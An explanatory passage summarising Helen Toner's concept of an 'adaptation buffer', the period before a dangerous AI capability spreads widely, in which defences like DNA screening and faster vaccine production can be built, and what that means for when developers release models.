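Toner calls the time between the first dangerous model and its widespread availability an *adaptation buffer*. The idea is broader than OpenAI's "defender's window" because it includes defences that don't use AI. Power grid operators can prepare for attacks, and governments can have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor outbreaks more closely, stockpile protective equipment, and pay for broad-spectrum antivirals and faster vaccine production. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

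As well as adaptation, she favours limited, temporary efforts to delay the spread of a dangerous ability, because they lengthen the buffer. In the two-period example, a delay could be worthwhile even if the developer learned nothing from it. For instance, if better defences cut the share of damage that continues after withdrawal from 100% to 10%, immediate release in the following period would no longer be worse than a trial.

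Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or the defences too hard to build. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several new threats could also arrive at once.

Adaptation also works far better for some harms than for others. A patch can fix a software flaw completely, but buyers can get around DNA screening if even one capable supplier doesn't take part. A person whose photograph is already online has no comparable defence, because anyone with an image generator that lacks safeguards can use the photograph.

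A developer should therefore apply the test using the defences that people have on the day of release. Plans for faster vaccine production may justify releasing a model in three years, but they would not protect anyone from a pathogen that the model helped someone make this year if it were released now.
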